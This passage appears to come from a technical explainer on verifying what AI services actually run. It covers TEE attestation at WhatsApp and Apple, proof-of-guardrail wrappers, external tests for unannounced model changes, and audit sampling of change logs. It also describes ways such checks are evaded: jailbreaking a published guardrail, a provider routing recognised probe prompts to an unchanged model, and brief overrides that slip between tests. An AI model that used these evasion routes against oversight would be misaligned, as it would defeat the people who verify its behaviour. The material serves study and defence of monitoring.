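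Anonymous routing matters because several versions of a prompt or threshold can be valid at once. If Meta could recognise a particular user, it could send her to servers with a looser threshold, even though every file they used would be in the log. To prevent this, the phone sends its initial request through Fastly, an internet company that removes the user's network address before passing the request to Meta. The phone also proves that it belongs to a real WhatsApp user without revealing which one.

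Hess and colleagues found that Meta could still direct requests from one geographic region to a chosen data centre. In principle, Meta could therefore give users in one region a threshold of 0.95 and everyone else 0.80. Hess and colleagues rated their finding informational, and it remains unresolved, although Meta argued that such targeting would become harder as more people used the service.

When the model needs recent information, it can send up to five web search queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, and use the results in its answer. The queries leave the TEE as readable text, and Meta passes them to a search provider. If Meta switched providers, answers could change even if the hashes of the model, prompt and thresholds stayed the same.

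In the function for effective configuration, attestation covers the program $f$ and its defaults $D$, and the logged files replace the repository revision $R$. Attestation doesn't cover the context $c$, such as the user's messages and language, which comes from the phone.

### A record on the user's phone

Anonymous routing makes it hard for Meta to work out afterwards which server handled a particular person's request. The user's phone can keep that record instead. WhatsApp offers transparency reports, which the phone generates at the user's request. Besides the messages, the response and the time, Meta lists these fields:

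- the attestation report and the certificates needed to check it
- hashes of the shared files that the TEE had loaded
- Cloudflare's signature, with its namespace, time and epoch
- the version of the app and the user's choice about web search

A report covers every TEE that processed the data, including those that ran the models. This is close to the record that was missing in the Claude Code and Grok cases, because it links one request to the configuration of the servers that handled it.

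Suppose a user gets a summary that leaves out an abusive message and suspects that someone changed a threshold. If her report includes the threshold file's hash, she can look it up in Cloudflare's log to find out when Meta registered that version. She can also compare the hash with the one in a friend's report from the same minute to see whether they had the same settings. If Meta then showed her or a regulator the file, either could hash it to check whether the server had loaded that file or a different one.

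The reports are off by default. A user who turns them on only after receiving a strange answer will probably have no attestation for that request. The phone also leaves out messages that are no longer available when it creates the report, so the report could lack the message that explains the result.

For a private file, the last step depends on Meta. If Meta had deleted the threshold file or refused to show it, the user could prove that the server loaded a file with that hash, but she would not know whether the threshold was 0.80 or 0.95.

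## Proving that a guardrail ran: Proof-of-Guardrail and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The WhatsApp user can't interpret her hash because Meta keeps the threshold file private. If an operator published its guardrail and settings, she could hash them herself and compare the hashes. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that works this way for AI agents, programs in which a model plans tasks and calls tools. The system is meant for users who have no particular reason to trust the developer. A developer might advertise a well-known guardrail but skip it, misconfigure it or run a weakened copy. Few developers would let users inspect the whole agent, because they treat their system prompts as trade secrets.

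### A public wrapper around a private agent

The system splits the service in two. A public program, the wrapper, contains the guardrail and its configuration, and all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through it. The agent, including its system prompt, stays private. A response is produced in five steps:

1. The developer starts the wrapper in a TEE, which records its measurement, $m$.
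2. The developer loads the private agent into the running wrapper.
3. A user sends a message, $x$. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response, $r$.
4. The wrapper computes a commitment to both texts, $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$, and the TEE signs a document containing $m$ and $d$.
5. The user receives the response and the signed document.

The user then checks that the signature traces back to the TEE platform's key, that $m$ matches the measurement she calculates from the public wrapper, and that $d$ matches the hash of the message she sent and the response she received. These checks took about 5 milliseconds in tests.

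If the wrapper contains a threshold of 0.80, raising it to 0.95 changes $m$, so the second check fails. The third check detects a response that someone altered or swapped afterwards. The wrapper can be set to hash $r$ alone, but a developer could then take "Yes, that dose is safe" from a conversation about one drug and present it, with a valid proof, as the answer to a question about another.

A proof covers only the response it comes with. In the demonstration, users ask a Telegram bot for the proof, a signed document. A dishonest developer could run a second copy of the agent without the guardrail and use it for people who never ask. Even a large number of valid proofs would therefore not show that the guardrail ran for every response.

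### Tests and running costs

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its model and AWS's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. The checks detected every change. The cryptography is designed to make such changes detectable, so the result mainly shows that the implementation had no obvious mistakes. The agent itself did not try to get around the guardrail in any of these trials.

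The tests used two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | Ordinary server | In the TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Generating a response in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
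| Generating a response in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing the signed document added about 100 milliseconds. The paper's introduction gives an average overhead of 34%, which matches the mean of the first two rows. The mean of all four rows is 30%.

The server cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), 18.5 times the $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month) for a small ordinary one. An enclave has to hold its whole system in memory, so it needs a larger machine. The ratio would be lower for an operator that already rents large servers.

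### A valid proof of a poor filter

In the same tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of false claims but also rejected 39% of true ones. A developer could supply a valid proof with each of the unsafe texts that Llama Guard missed.

Publishing the guardrail also helps a developer who wants to defeat it, because he can test prompts against his own copy until one gets misleading answers through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that jailbreaks its guardrail and then offers false advice along with a valid proof. They warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. Since most users can't judge a guardrail from its code, they propose that users insist on ones that researchers have tested and come to regard as best practice.

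Meta's private prompts and thresholds for WhatsApp are harder to game, but outsiders can't judge them.

### What can change behind the same measurement

The TEE measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent, so the developer could rewrite the agent's system prompt every day without changing $m$. If Grok had been the private agent in such a wrapper, xAI could have added the July 2025 instructions and every proof would still have been valid. The guardrail would have checked the replies, but users would have had no sign that the prompt had changed.

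The agent could also interfere with the wrapper if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to material that can't be executed, such as prompts.

A TEE can measure private material without revealing it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications. Applicants shouldn't see the scoring rubric, because they would tailor their applications to it. The TEE therefore signs a record that ties each application and its score to measurements of the model and the rubric. An appeals board can then check that the agency used the declared version. In the same way, a wrapper could include the private agent's hash in each signed document. Users would learn that the prompt had changed between Monday and Tuesday, but not how.

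Outside services are harder to cover. In the tests, the wrapper called GPT-5.1 over the internet and reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to hosted models. The TEE had measured the code that called the classifier, but the classifier ran on someone else's machine. If its host had replaced it with a cheaper version, or a fault had made it return "safe" every time, all three checks would still have passed. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but users have to trust the provider for the rest.

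Running the classifier in a TEE would close that gap but reduce throughput. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as Llama Guard 3, on an NVIDIA graphics chip with its protections switched on. The throughput overhead was 63% when the server handled one request at a time and fell to 35% for batches of 64.

### Software releases on Private Cloud Compute

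Apple also attests the servers that run the models. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too complex for an iPhone or Mac to process itself. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the system, Apple promised to record the measurements of all code on these servers in an append-only transparency log. It also promised to publish every production software image, including the operating system and applications, within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if an update is already available.

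Before sending a request, the device checks the server's attestation and looks for the measured release in the log. It encrypts the request's key only for servers that pass both checks. A server running unlisted software might receive the encrypted request but couldn't read it.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the programs and start a release on their own Mac. They can then modify it to see how it behaves. This is more than Meta offers for WhatsApp's private prompts, but the programs are mostly compiled. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that Apple has published only part of the source code and that outsiders can't rebuild the images from it.

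Dittmar and colleagues also found a difference between the published source code and the live service. Each device has a token showing that it is entitled to use PCC, and the published code verifies the token's signature. When they overwrote the signature with zeros and sent a request, the server answered normally. They write that the check "does not seem to be activated", but they don't establish why. This did little immediate harm, because the server still required a second, valid token. However, an auditor who relied on the source code would have assumed that the signature check was working.

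### Configuration that changes between releases

Changing a setting can switch off a check without new software, and PCC has settings of this kind. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms and documents, recorded an update to Apple's security guide on 7 July. The guide's contents list, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, includes a chapter on "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets", which Apple uses to manage a server's behaviour between restarts. One appendix covers the server's configuration parameters, and another lists the programs whose settings Apple can update while they are running.

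So one logged release can behave in more than one way. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write a simplified version of the device's test as

$$A(B) = \text{VerifyAttestation}(m(B)) \land m(B) \in L$$

where $B$ is the server's software, $m(B)$ its measurement and $L$ the log. The device accepts the server if both parts are true. A setting that arrives after the measurement affects neither part, unless Apple includes it in the attestation separately. Husain and Nguyen note that the log doesn't automatically prove how each authorised program, model or runtime configuration treats private data.

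As with Meta's environment variables, limiting the permitted values would reduce the damage but leave no record of which value was in use. An auditor could determine the value for a given day only if it appeared in the attestation or a dated log.

Husain and Nguyen built a small simulation to show that a client can accept a server that keeps user data. Two servers running different programs processed the same 27 photographs. The simulated log listed both programs, both passed the client's checks, and they returned identical files. But one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly. The simulation is not evidence that Apple does this. The two programs had different measurements, so researchers could in principle catch the one that kept data by studying its published image. But if a runtime setting turned the storage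 on, the measurement would be the same whether the storage was on or off.

People with administrative access can also change settings. Schambach and colleagues explain that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside an attested virtual machine and control it fully. The administrator could then edit a threshold after the measurement. Apple's design rules out such privileged access, and researchers can check the published images for it.

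In June 2026 Apple began running some PCC requests on Google's cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, devices still trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple keeps an append-only record of the Google machines involved. But Apple was phasing in the full set of protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the Google service was a preview and that Apple's own servers were running alongside it. An investigator looking into a request from that July would need to know which kind of server handled it and which protections were already in place. The accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined Apple's controls over how it sets up PCC servers, but according to Apple (2026) the examination covered May 2025 to April 2026, before the expansion.

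### What customers of commercial services can verify

Most operators rent models through an API, and few can get evidence like this. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, based on documentation that four large providers had published by 22 May 2026. None of the four lets customers verify through the API that an answer came from a particular model in a TEE. Ansari rates such verification "near-term", meaning two to three years away, and attributes its absence to the providers' product decisions rather than missing technology. A certificate tying each answer to its input, the model's weights and the TEE would need perhaps five to ten more years of research.

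| Service | Can customers verify the software behind an ordinary call? | Closest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | No | Signatures on the model's reasoning |
| OpenAI's API | No | None of this kind |
| Google Vertex AI | No | Signatures on reasoning, and TEEs that customers can rent separately |
| Amazon Bedrock | No | TEEs that customers can rent separately |

The signatures on reasoning let the provider confirm that its own model wrote the reasoning a customer sends back in a later request. Customers can't use them to determine which software or settings were in use.

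Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, treating it as OpenAI's product with Microsoft's business controls added. But Bicakci describes an Azure service for confidential inference that runs a language model in a TEE. Its public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. This is close to what an auditor would want, but it is a separate offering, so the insurer with the loosened filter shouldn't assume that its ordinary Azure deployment has the same protection. Bicakci also mentions that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. Ansari found no such feature in Anthropic's product documentation, but both can be right because Anthropic could publish a design without offering it to customers.

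Some smaller companies already offer more. Prem, a provider of confidential AI services, publishes code that lets customers check attestation reports in their own browser. Other companies' apps can now use PCC too, according to Wombatech's developer blog post *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute*.

A bank that uses Bedrock could produce part of the evidence itself by running a wrapper in a Nitro Enclave, as Jin and colleagues did, but it would have to put its own guardrail inside the enclave. If the wrapper instead called the guardrail that AWS hosts, the signed document would identify the code that made the call, but an edit to the draft guardrail at 14:00 would not change $m$.

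## Detecting unannounced changes from outside: hourly tests of 189 model endpoints

Customers who can't get attestation can still send a model the same request every hour and compare the answers. The test has to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation and be cheap enough to keep running. Chauvin and colleagues, who pointed out that customers can't verify a version-pinned model, developed a test that uses a one-letter prompt and costs cents a year. They ran it on 189 endpoints, each a web address where one provider serves one model.

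Earlier tests compared longer passages of text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten completions for each of 20 to 25 prompts and compared them with completions from Meta's published Llama weights. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but hourly audits would not be cheap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the method usually did little better than chance at detecting model copies with reduced numerical precision. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce a false alarm.

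### Log probabilities and the test statistic

A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a token, so a probability of 0.61 becomes about −0.5 and a probability of 1 becomes 0. Some APIs return log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.61 to 0.55, a customer can see the change in the log probabilities even when the model still writes the same word.

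Because log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, the test compares averages:

1. Send the letter "x" several times in each of two periods, requesting one token of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest log probability on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probabilities within each period.
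4. Find the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then take the mean of those differences.

With $n$ tokens, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the averages for token $i$, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here is a small invented example with two tokens and three responses per period.

| Token | First period | Average | Second period | Average | Difference |
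|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.57, −0.60, −0.63 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.15, −1.20, −1.25 | −1.20 | −0.96, −1.00, −1.04 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

So $S = (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15$. A permutation test checks whether that is more than chance variation. It pools the six responses, splits them into two groups of three in each of the 20 possible ways, and recalculates $S$ each time. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give 0.15 or more. The p-value is the share of splits with an $S$ at least as large as the real one, which is 2/20, or 0.10.

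With three responses per period, the p-value cannot fall below 0.10, however large the change. The controlled tests used ten per period, which gives 184,756 ways to split the responses between the two periods, enough for much smaller p-values.

### The controlled benchmark

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They trained some copies further on between 1 and 512 conversations, either by updating all the weights or by using a lighter method called LoRA. In other copies, they removed some of the weights or added random noise to them. They mixed the test prompts with other traffic to imitate a busy server.

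They compared their method with model equality testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They scored each by AUC, the chance that the test statistic is higher when comparing the original model with an altered one than when comparing it with itself. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
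| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so log-probability tracking isn't clearly better overall, but it is cheaper and more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the loss of one in every 1,024 weights, whereas the algebra questions required a loss of one in 16 and model equality testing required a loss of half. LoRA training was hard for every method to detect because it barely changes the weights.

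The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at the prices the paper gives for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Ten fresh requests every hour would cost about $1.40, and the other methods' costs would rise proportionally. Replacing the one-letter prompt "x" with prompts of up to 33 tokens improved the AUC by only about 0.01.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The field study covered ten providers and ran for more than four months. It monitored each endpoint for about 83 days on average.

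With 189 endpoints tested every hour, the usual 5% significance level would produce about 227 false alarms a day even if no provider changed anything, so Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule. Every hour they compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

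An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The invented example, at 0.15, would not have counted. The benchmark shows that the method can detect a single step of further training, but the field study tested for much larger shifts and probably missed many small ones.

The hourly tests found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Chutes had 11, Fireworks nine, Nebius seven and Lambda six, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints tested belonged to companies that mainly host such models. But the rate was also lower at OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which together had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 at the other seven providers. A host can change how it runs an open-weight model, even though customers might expect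 the model to stay the same because its weights are public.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitoring system, which sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with an earlier set. In December 2025 it flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but searching Parasail's prompts for an unrecorded edit would not have found the cause. Outside tests show that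 behaviour changed, whereas attestation like WhatsApp's identifies the files a server loaded.

Short changes are also easy to miss. If a provider ran a different system prompt for one hour, the change would affect only one of the 24 responses in a window, so $S$ would rise by about 1/24 of the true shift.

The method also depends on providers' cooperation. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, or 23%, returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider could also recognise a prompt of just "x" arriving every hour and send it to an unchanged copy of the model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage the provider's reputation more than the hidden update would.

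### Prompts on the border between two answers

A second method needs only the text of the answer. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (February 2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for "border inputs", which are prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied.

If two tokens' scores differ by $\delta$ and the temperature is $\tau$, the model picks the leading one with probability

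$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/\tau}}$$

Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, ignoring all others, and a small update gives one of them a logit lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. If one token had already been well ahead, the model would have chosen it nearly every time both before and after the update, so its answers would not reveal the update.

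In theory, exact ties should be extremely rare, but they are common in practice, probably because computers round the scores and the scores fluctuate. To find ties, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. They then collect 50 reference answers to each of five of these prompts. Each later check needs only three new answers per prompt. If nothing has changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, but all five prompts do so in only about one in 1,000 checks.

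On a benchmark of nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that used only text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. In a search of 131 commercial endpoints, 73% had at least one border input among the first 1,000 prompts. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock were unsuitable because they hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token.

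The researchers also checked a separate group of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted only changes that lasted at least four days, and found eight. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size on 29 January. This match is some evidence that the changelog is accurate, but it doesn't show that the changelog is complete, because the four-day rule would miss most emergency overrides.

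### Checking a reseller's model

Many customers buy access through resellers, or relays, which could charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this. It uses five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. When models choose "at random", they pick some options more often than others, and the options they favour differ from one model to another.

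The auditor first collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a source she trusts, usually the model's developer. She then sends each prompt to the reseller 50 times and uses a chi-squared test, which compares how often each answer appears. This gives a p-value $p_j$ for each of the $J = 5$ prompts, and she combines them with the formula

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

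The formula gives great weight to small p-values. If the five prompts gave p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined value would be about 0.005, so the test could still detect a substitution that only one prompt revealed.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. The average test result clearly separated every substitution from honest service. For the four advertised models they studied in more detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

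The researchers also kept the same model and changed its configuration in up to 26 ways, including different system prompts. An alarm in these trials is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to know which model she is getting, but a correct detection for someone interested in configuration.

Detection rates varied widely. The test detected a change at least 99% of the time when DeepSeek's Flash model was told to answer directly, use lower case or reply in a structured format. Minor changes to Claude Sonnet 5.5, such as a neutral system prompt, went undetected in at least 69% of tests. Some of the larger changes told the model which option to prefer, which directly affects what the test measures. It is unknown whether instructions like those added to Grok in July 2025 would affect which number a model picks most often.

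### Which settings an outside test can detect

Chauvin and colleagues list system prompts among the changes they hope to detect, but their benchmark altered only weights. A new system prompt would probably change the log probabilities, since the model reads it before the letter "x". Leshin and colleagues also name system prompts as a cause of instability but did not include one in their controlled tests.

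| Change | Log-probability tracking with "x" | Counting blocked requests |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Probably detects it, but untested | Only if the model's answers become more or less harmful |
| Reduced numerical precision | Probably detects it | Unlikely |
| New default temperature | No, if the API reports log probabilities before temperature is applied | Unlikely |
| Filter threshold raised from 0.80 to 0.95 | No | Yes, with suitable requests |

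Temperature changes are also hard to detect from text. Leshin and colleagues' system detected most changes at the next hourly check, but it needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

The threshold matters most for safety, but log-probability tracking can't detect a change to it, even one that loosens the filter. A separate classifier applies the threshold after the model has calculated its probabilities. The model's response to "x" is presumably harmless, so the filter lets it through whether the threshold is 0.80 or 0.95.

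### Counting what the filter blocks

Outsiders can test a filter by sending it text and counting how much it blocks. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test for refusals, in which a system asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. The system detected unannounced changes, such as a rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel in August 2025, but not their causes. Refusal counts also include refusals unrelated to the subject of the text, as in GPT-4.1's first run, when the model gave the article's length as a reason for 103 of its 166 refusals.

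Low rates make small changes expensive to detect. To compare two periods in which a filter blocks shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of requests, a tester needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

requests in each period. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Requests sent | Blocked before | Blocked after | Requests needed per period |
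|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless text | 2% | 1.5% | About 10,800 |
| Prompts near the threshold | 60% | 40% | About 95 |

In the first row, the filter has stopped blocking a quarter of what it used to block, yet the difference is only half a percentage point. The test in the second row needs less than a hundredth as many requests because, on the same principle as border inputs, every prompt is close to the point where the filter's decision changes.

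The model words its answer differently each time, so answers to the same prompt can score on either side of the filter's threshold. If the classifier scores the answers to one question between 0.70 and 0.95, a filter set at 0.80 will block some and pass others. The tester can find such questions by sending many candidates several times each and keeping those with mixed results. She then needs new requests to measure the starting rate, because a question that was blocked six times out of ten may have a true rate above or below 60%. If it does, later results would move towards that rate even if the threshold stayed the same.

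OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier that developers can call separately, makes a change in the filter's threshold much easier to detect because it returns both scores and a verdict. If a text keeps the same score but the verdict changes, the threshold has moved, and one well-chosen text may be enough to show it. Most operators don't show users their filter's scores.

Repeating the test creates the false-alarm problem again, since a daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, in which the tester watches a continuous series of results and balances false alarms against delay in detecting a change. It notes that the change may be in the refusal policy as well as in the model. Such methods can combine weak evidence from several days, but they would miss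 a filter that someone loosens for ten minutes between tests.

A fall in blocked requests could also mean that the model has started giving milder answers. Running both kinds of test on the same service helps to distinguish the two explanations. If the log probabilities stay steady while the filter blocks fewer answers, the classifier or its threshold has probably changed. If both change together, the model or its system prompt is the more likely cause.

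Even a well-designed test measures only the settings that apply to the account sending the requests. If a flag rule loosens the filter only for security researchers, a tester with an ordinary account could send 95 requests a day for a year without detecting the change.

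## Testing whether a change log is complete: the auditor's method

An auditor inside a company can see things that an outside tester can't, such as the accounts in a flag group and the servers' own records. But she can still miss an unlogged override if she starts from the wrong list.

### Two directions of testing

Suppose a change log entry records that a filter's threshold was lowered from 0.85 to 0.80 on 3 March. The auditor can check the servers' records to see whether the servers began using 0.80 that day. If they did, the recorded change happened.

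The auditor can also start with a request that a server handled on 9 March, find out which threshold the server applied, and look in the log for an entry that explains it. If the server applied 0.95 and no entry explains that value, the log is incomplete.

Auditors call the first direction vouching and the second tracing, and financial auditors need both. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of US public companies, distinguishes the claim that recorded transactions occurred from the claim that the accounts include every transaction they should. It also treats tests for overstatement and understatement as different designs. A change log is overstated if it lists a change no server applied, and understated if it omits an override. An auditor who vouches for every entry and finds them all true still can't tell whether the log omits any changes.

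Vouching would have caught the error at Knight Capital, because checking all eight servers against the deployment record would have revealed the one without the new code. It would have missed the deprecated instructions in Grok in July 2025, because they had no entry in the change log. Finding them required starting from the text the model received.

AS 1105 covers audits of financial statements, so it doesn't bind someone auditing an AI service, but its advice on evidence is useful there too. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence she obtains indirectly. Asking staff is not enough by itself to show that a control works. Watching a process shows only how it worked at that moment, and people may behave differently when watched. An auditor who announces a Tuesday visit and finds every server using 0.80 has learned little about the previous Saturday night.

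### Lists from the ticket system

Many companies track planned changes as tickets, which record who requested, tested and approved each change. Several kinds of audit examine this process. *What is IT Change Management?*, a page by the audit firm Linford & Co, explains that SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports both cover a service company's change-management controls. SOC 1 concerns controls that affect customers' financial reporting, and SOC 2 concerns security and related matters.

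A common test is to ask for a list of the year's tickets, pick some at random and check that each change was approved before release. Suppose the list has 412 tickets and the auditor picks 25, all properly approved. If an engineer set a threshold to 0.95 in an admin console without opening a ticket, that change isn't on the list, so the auditor wouldn't find it even by checking all 412 tickets.

Under AS 1105, an auditor who relies on information produced by the company should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. These tests can easily be too narrow. The auditor might watch an employee export the tickets, check the date range and confirm that the file and the ticket system both contain 412 tickets. That shows the file is a full copy of the ticket system, but not that every change had a ticket. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and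 Reports* (2024) lists the testing of company-produced information among the common areas of deficiency from the regulator's 2021 and 2022 inspections of audit firms.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns in *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit* that testing only tickets from the ticket system may not be enough. It advises auditors to find out who can change production and who can alter each repository's review rules. If six people can edit a threshold in a console without a ticket, the ticket list is complete only if they opened a ticket for every edit.

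Some auditors' requests start from production instead. In *Software/Infrastructure Change Ticket for a Sample of Production Changes*, a help page from the compliance company Thoropass, Richards asks for the ticket behind each sampled production change. This is the right direction, but if the list of production changes comes from the deployment tool, it will again omit console edits. The auditor can merge the deployment history with the cloud provider's audit log, the flag platform's log and the override log, then look for changes without a ticket.

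Some of those records come from suppliers but reach the auditor through the company, which could have edited them. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) describes a new requirement for this situation, effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors must understand how the company received and handled the outside data. They must also test whether the company modified it, or test the controls that should prevent this. For a CloudTrail log, it would be simpler to get read-only access and view the log in AWS.

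Even a merged list contains only changes that a person or program made, so it leaves out fallback values and missed deployments. To find these, the auditor has to sample the effective configuration of individual production requests.

### A sample of 60 requests

Suppose the auditor wants to test a year of a chatbot's traffic:

1. She draws 60 requests at random from the load balancer's records for the whole year.
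2. For each request, she gets the threshold that the server applied, from a record made at the time.
3. She looks in the log for an entry that put that value in force for that server and account at that moment.
4. If there is no such entry, she marks the request as unmatched.

If a share $p$ of all requests ran with settings that the log doesn't explain, the chance that all 60 sampled requests match is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance equal to 5%:

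$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If all 60 requests match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log fails to explain at most about 4.9% of requests. For a service with a million requests a day, that still allows up to about 49,000 unexplained requests daily. If one doesn't match, the bound rises to about 7.7%, but the unmatched request matters more than the new percentage because it gives her a real override to investigate.

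The calculation assumes the 60 requests are independent random draws from the whole year. Sixty requests from one server on one afternoon would provide little more evidence than a single request.

The auditor's result also depends on what she samples from. If she picked 60 commits and found that all had reached production, the same formula would put an upper bound of 4.9% on the share of commits that never took effect. It would give no bound on missing entries, because an override without a commit could not be selected.

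A sample of requests can miss quiet servers, because busy ones appear in it far more often. The auditor should therefore draw a second sample from a list of servers, giving each one the same chance of selection. She should take that list from the load balancer's records or the cloud provider's bill rather than the repository, which may omit a copy of the filter that an engineer started by hand. On a live server, she can also test the filter by sending a text that scores 0.85 and seeing whether the server blocks it. That would catch a program that reports a threshold of 0.80 but applies 0.90.

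### Rare, brief and targeted overrides

Random sampling is a poor way to find the overrides that auditors most want to catch. The table shows four examples over one year, assuming steady traffic and equal use by every account and server.

| Unlogged setting | Share of the year's requests | Chance that 60 requests include one | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old threshold on one of 400 servers, all year | 0.25% | 14% | About 1,200 |
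| Override on all servers for 11 hours 15 minutes | 0.13% | 7% | About 2,300 |
| Looser filter for 200 of a million accounts, all year | 0.02% | 1.2% | About 15,000 |
| Override on all servers for 60 seconds | 0.0002% | 0.01% | About 1.6 million |

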